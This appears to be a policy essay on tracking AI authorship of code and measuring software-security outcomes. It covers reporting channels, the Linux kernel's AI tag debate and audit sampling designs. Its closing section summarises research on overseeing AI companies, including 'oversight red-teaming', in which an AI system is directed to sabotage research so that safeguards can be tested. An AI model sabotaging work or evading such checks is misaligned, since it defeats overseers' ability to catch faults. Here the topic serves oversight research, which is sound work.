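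For governments, the best reason to track authorship is that code written by the same model can have the same faults. Suppose 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain serious mistake. About 100 will make it. If they all use one model instead, and there is a 1% chance that it makes the mistake for all of them, the expected number is still 100. But there is now a 99% chance that no company is affected and a 1% chance that a single attack works against all 10,000. Past outcomes would therefore probably make the shared model look safer than the independent developers.

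If a company can look up which tool and model version wrote a piece of code, it can find the affected parts when someone discovers a shared fault, without a public label on every line. The record needs both the tool and the model because, as Theodore Ts'o pointed out in the kernel discussion, the choice of tool also matters, and one tool can run different models. A summary by the agent may not be enough, since *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* found that AI-generated summaries of session logs obscured some of the agent's decisions.

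### A small set of indicators

Five indicators would cover most of the path from writing code to harm. Each applies to all code, whoever wrote it.

| Indicator | What a worsening would mean | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk alerts at release, in total and per KLOC | If only the total rises, there is more code of the same released quality. If density rises too, the code or the checks have got worse. | New scanner rules or a different mix of languages |
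| Share of planted flaws that checks catch | Reviewers and tools are missing more. | Harder planted flaws |
| Share of serious vulnerabilities still open after 30 days, for both patching and installation | Vendors or their customers are falling behind. | A sudden batch of discoveries in old code |
| Exploited vulnerabilities, split into zero-days and n-days | Attackers are doing more harm. If n-days lead the rise, faster installation would help most. | Better detection of attacks |
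| Failed deployments, as a number and a rate | Users are experiencing more outages or broken features. | A broader definition of failure |

The share of code written by AI would help explain changes in the listed indicators, although it is not one of them. For a sample of releases, companies could report alerts and failed deployments separately for AI-written, human-written and mixed code, and record the tool and model version. A shared fault is a likely cause if alerts rise only in code from one version, while weaker checking or a change in the scanner is more likely if they rise across all the code.

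The first two indicators are most useful together. Dividing the density at release by the share of flaws that the checks miss gives an estimate of the density before checking. In the opening example, this estimate falls from 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 in the earlier year to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 in the later one. A government could then see that AI had made the code cleaner, that the checks had become weaker and that the volume had tripled. Real estimates would be much rougher, because scanners miss flaws and planted flaws differ from natural ones. But if the scanner and the type of planted flaw stayed the same, the direction of each change could still show whether to focus on better models or more checking.

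## Who could collect the data, and how?

Governments already collect a lot of information about flawed software, but none of the main channels has a standard place to record whether AI wrote the faulty code. The simplest improvement would be to add that question to a form companies already fill in.

### What the existing channels record

| Channel | What it records | Who takes part | Field for AI authorship |
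|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | Product, affected versions, type of weakness | Vendors and researchers who request an identifier | None |
| US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | CVE identifier, product, deadline for federal agencies to fix it | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, compiles it | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act reports | Exploited vulnerabilities, severe incidents, fixes | Manufacturers that sell in the EU | None |
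| Software bills of materials | Components in a product, with suppliers and versions | Suppliers whose customers or regulators ask for one | None |
| US secure-development attestations | A supplier's statement that it follows certain practices | Suppliers to federal agencies that still ask | None |
| UK Software Security Code of Practice | Nothing centrally, since it is a list of 14 principles | Companies that volunteer | None |
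| Official business surveys | Whether a business uses AI | A random sample of businesses | None |

The EU's reporting channel is the newest and probably the most useful. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says the duty covers products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later.

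The version of the form that ENISA (2026) described in September has 38 fields. They cover the product, the attack, the fix and much else, but not who or what wrote the faulty code. The closest is a field of at most 255 characters for the root cause, which exists for severe incidents but not for exploited vulnerabilities. A manufacturer could mention AI in one of the longer descriptions, but occasional mentions wouldn't be enough to produce reliable statistics.

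ENISA could add a question to the form about who wrote the faulty code, with four possible answers: human, AI, mixed or unknown. The form already uses "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" for whether an incident looks malicious. The question would belong in the final report, because a manufacturer may not have found the faulty line within the first 24 hours.

Such a question would produce little data. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, or about 210 a year. If manufacturers reported all of them and half involved AI-written code, the margin of error on that share would be about seven percentage points. To judge whether 50% was high or low, the EU would also need to know how much of the code in those products AI wrote.

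The first data aren't public yet. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page mentions an upgrade on 4 November 2026 but doesn't say how many notifications have been received. The platform opened with mandatory reports only, and voluntary reporting has no start date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Voluntary reports would matter here because they can include flaws that nobody has exploited.

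A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. The minimum contents that the US government set for these lists in 2021 include an "author", but this means whoever compiled the list, not whoever wrote the code. If an AI model puts a flaw into a popular library, the lists can still help measure exposure by showing which products contain that library. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up these lists from December 2027, but not to publish them.

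The US attestation form, which CISA released in 2024, is more relevant. Suppliers had to state that they kept records of where their own and third-party code came from, as far as feasible. But they gave the government only the signed form, not the records, and the form didn't mention AI authorship. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form. The UK code, published in 2025, is voluntary and sets out good practice without setting up any data collection.

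Statistics offices, unlike DX and JetBrains, can draw a random sample from a register of businesses for their surveys. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat already ask whether businesses use AI. They could also ask software-producing businesses what share of last month's merged changes AI wrote, and what share nobody but the developer had examined. The answers would still be estimates, but they would represent a known population.

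### Marking code as it is written

All of these channels depend on somebody knowing where the code came from. The simplest record is a co-author line in the commit message, which some agents add by default. Galster and colleagues used these lines to collect 148,519 AI-co-authored commits from 3,392 projects. Other tools rarely leave such a record. Khosravani and Mockus found GitHub Copilot's configuration files in 92,276 projects, but found traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

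One proposal is a standard line for AI use in commit messages, modelled on the "Signed-off-by" line that contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code. A project can reject any commit that lacks a sign-off, because every commit needs one. But if only AI-written commits need an AI line, a missing line could mean either that a person wrote the code or that someone forgot to add the line. Requiring every commit to declare "AI", "mixed" or "none" would avoid this ambiguity, though everyone would have to add one more line.

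Gilbert (2025) circulated an early proposal for a Linux kernel tag to disclose the use of AI and other tools. Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that the kernel had long accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests without labels. The kernel later adopted the "Assisted-by" tag anyway, and its documentation still included the shortened form, "Assisted-by: LLM", in September 2026.

That month Linus Torvalds remarked that AI was easy to blame for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tag could have been used to check properly whether AI was the cause. Many contributors ignored the rule, so a count of tags would have given only a minimum for AI use, but a sudden jump would have been a useful clue.

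In October the Linux kernel's maintainers agreed to remove the AI tag requirement, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026). Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) also reported the change. By early November the kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution, but it still had its rule on human review.

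Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but they want the explanation in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of patches and is not normally kept in the code's permanent history. This helps reviewers, who were the tag's main defenders. In the debate over Jeff Layton's patch, one maintainer wrote "I don't care about stats" and wanted only a signal of how to review the code.

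LPAR is largely right that nobody will be able to tell readily whether AI introduced a defect. A researcher could match cover letters in the kernel's public mailing-list archives to commits, but the work would be slow and the wording inconsistent. LPAR goes too far in arguing that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the US, where AI-generated material has no copyright. The kernel contains decades of human-written code, which copyright still covers. However, the US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify AI-generated parts, which gives companies a legal reason to record authorship.

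Open formats such as Cursor's Agent Trace can record authorship line by line. When an agent writes the online shop's surname search, the editor could save a record that lines 10 to 42 came from a particular model. Line numbers change as people edit the file, so a program checking a year later who wrote line 57 would use git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then look up the record for that commit. A squash merge would break the link unless the tool copied the old records to the new commit.

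### Three objections to marking

Anyone can delete a mark, but a statistician can still estimate the total number of AI-written changes by measuring what share of them lack marks. Suppose auditors use tool logs to identify a random sample of 200 AI-written changes and find marks on 80 of them, or 40%. A company with 1,000 marked changes then probably has about 2,500 AI-written ones (1,000 ÷ 0.4). With a sample of 200, the plausible range is roughly 2,100 to 3,000.

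The correction doesn't make fault rates comparable, because careless developers may mark less of their work. To compare the rates, companies need records that don't depend on each developer's cooperation, such as logs on the employer's server.

Another objection is that contributors will be punished for disclosing AI use. During the kernel debate, a developer asked whether a tag meant that reviewers should give a patch extra review or ignore it. One maintainer replied that they used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. Contributors who expect a lower priority have a reason not to disclose. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that he can ask contributors who seem to be hiding AI use, and that those who lie are responsible for doing so.

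His answer may be good enough for a reviewer who knows the contributors, but it won't produce an unbiased count. A statistics office could promise that nobody will use a firm's answers against it, and publish only totals. The kernel's new arrangement does the opposite, showing the disclosure to the reviewer but omitting it from the permanent history. Banning AI-written code would give contributors even more reason to hide their use of AI. Torvalds opposes such a ban, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

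The hardest objection to answer is that people and AI often write code together. The tag "Assisted-by: LLM" could describe anything from a translated commit message to a patch that its contributor doesn't understand. One kernel developer suggested adding a note about what the model did. Ryabitsev, who had doubted the need for a tag a year earlier, found it easy to make an agent list its tasks, such as design, code and tests. Christian Brauner preferred to let each part of the kernel set its own rule, which would suit maintainers but make totals hard to compare.

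Under the kernel's rule, contributors were also not supposed to list basic tools such as editors, even though many editors now include AI autocomplete. No label is likely to record every autocomplete suggestion that a programmer accepts. Agents' commits are easier to classify. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 commits whose messages had genuine agent signatures and judged that a person had written only seven of them (4.8%) with the agent as co-author. The share may differ in the full set of commits, but this result suggests that a simple label could work fairly well for agents even if it fails for autocomplete.

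### Four ways to collect the data

| Design | Coverage | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary panel of firms | Volume, review and faults at firms that join | Low | Well-run firms are more likely to join |
| Aggregate telemetry from AI tool makers | AI output across many firms, but little about review or faults | Low for governments | Leaves out human-written code and some AI tools |
| Mandatory reporting for critical software | Every firm within the law's scope | High | Firms can choose flattering definitions |
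| Random audits | A small sample from any population with a complete list | Moderate, but high per change | Refusals, if firms can refuse |

A voluntary panel would be the quickest to set up, and its members could agree on definitions before any law required them. But firms would choose whether to join, which would bias the results, and recruiting more firms like the existing members wouldn't correct this. Suppose 30% of firms join and leave 10% of their changes unreviewed, while the other 70% leave 40% unreviewed. If all firms merge the same number of changes, the panel's figure would be 10%, but the true share would be 31%. A panel is better at showing trends, provided the same firms stay in it.

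A few tool makers could collect telemetry from thousands of firms and publish totals without revealing any customer's code. AI companies already compile similar figures about themselves. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised.

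A tool maker usually knows how many lines its model wrote but not how many lines people typed, so it can't calculate AI's share of the code on its own. It also may not know what happened to the code after the developer accepted it. Models that companies run on their own computers may send no telemetry. Tool makers also have a commercial interest in the result, so an outside body would have to set the definitions and check a sample of the logs.

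Mandatory reporting avoids the bias of relying on volunteers. Legislators could use the Cyber Resilience Act's existing product categories (default, important and critical) instead of writing their own definition of critical software, and ENISA's form already has a field for the category. They could start with important and critical products and ask for yearly figures on alerts at release, review coverage and the share of code written by AI.

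The drawbacks are that a law takes time to pass, reporting would burden small firms, and firms would be tempted to report whatever looks best. For example, a firm could count an AI agent's approval as "review" unless the law excluded it. The Act also covers only products on the market, so it would miss software that a company builds for itself, such as the shop's in-house search or a bank's internal payment system, which could be far more important.

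Random audits would cost more per change, but they could verify information that the other designs leave unchecked. An auditor can open a change, look at the tool logs, see who approved it and ask that person about it. Audits would also measure the errors in the cheaper sources. For instance, if telemetry and audits cover the same firms, the audits can show how much AI-written code the telemetry missed.

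### What 1,000 merged changes can show

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 changes at random from a complete list of merged changes and finds that nobody except the developer who wrote or requested the code examined 300 of them. The estimated unreviewed share is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) = 2.8 percentage points

The margin of error is widest when the share is 50%, at 3.1 points, so 1,000 changes are enough to estimate the unreviewed share to within about three points, whatever it is. The size of the full list hardly affects this. The same sample size would be enough for 30,000 changes, roughly what Anthropic merges in a day, or for 30 million.

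Changes from the same firm resemble one another, though, because they go through the same review process. An auditor who visits only a few firms therefore learns less than the number of changes suggests. The sample is worth only as much as a simple random sample of

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

where *n* is the number of changes, *m* is the number taken from each firm and *r* measures how alike a firm's changes are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.1, taking 100 changes from each of ten firms gives the precision of only 92 independent changes, and the margin grows to 9.4 points. Taking two changes from each of 500 firms keeps it at 3.0 points. It is better to audit many firms lightly than a few thoroughly, even if the travel and paperwork cost more.

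Refusals can make the estimate more uncertain than random sampling does. If firms withhold 200 of the 1,000 sampled changes and 30% of the other 800 are unreviewed, the true share in the sample could be from 24% (if all the withheld changes were reviewed) to 44% (if none were). This is the best argument for giving auditors a legal right to see the records.

The sample could also be used to compare AI-written with human-written changes. With 500 of each and an unreviewed share near 30%, the margin of error for the difference in unreviewed share would be 5.7 percentage points, ignoring any similarity between changes from the same firm. That would usually be enough to detect a gap of ten points, but not one of three.

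Serious flaws are much rarer, so the same audit would measure them less precisely. If the average change has 100 lines and the code has 0.5 serious flaws per thousand lines, the whole sample contains about 50 flaws. Chance could move that number to 36 or 64, and inspectors would miss some of them.

Checking who reviewed a change might take half an hour, so checking all 1,000 changes in the sample would take one person 500 hours, or about twelve weeks. Searching every line for flaws would take far longer. A sensible audit would check the review records of all 1,000 changes and search a random subset for flaws.

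### What researchers have asked for

The proposals closest to these designs concern AI companies. Chan and colleagues (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues summarise, want organisations to track how far AI has automated their research. They propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company looks back at its defects and records how serious each one was, how long it took to find and how much human and automated review the work had received. A company could keep the same kind of records for ordinary software.

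Chan and colleagues also propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. This resembles planting flaws in code before review, but safeguards that catch deliberate sabotage may still miss accidental mistakes.

Bodkin and colleagues object that it is hard to know what value of such a measure should make a company stop, so they prefer audits that a team can fail. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automated research without thresholds that would trigger limits. The objection is strong if the aim is to control a single company, but it matters less for a government that doesn't yet know the size of the problem and needs a baseline before it can choose a sensible threshold.

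Other proposals deal with who would do the checking. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe levels of assurance for AI companies. From the second level up, outside auditors would have deep access for months. Hadfield and Clark (2026) want governments to require AI developers to submit to government-licensed private regulators. These regulators could recruit specialists faster than a ministry, but they would depend on fees from the industry they inspect. If the government drew the random sample and assigned the auditors, firms at least could not choose which code changes to show or who looked at them.
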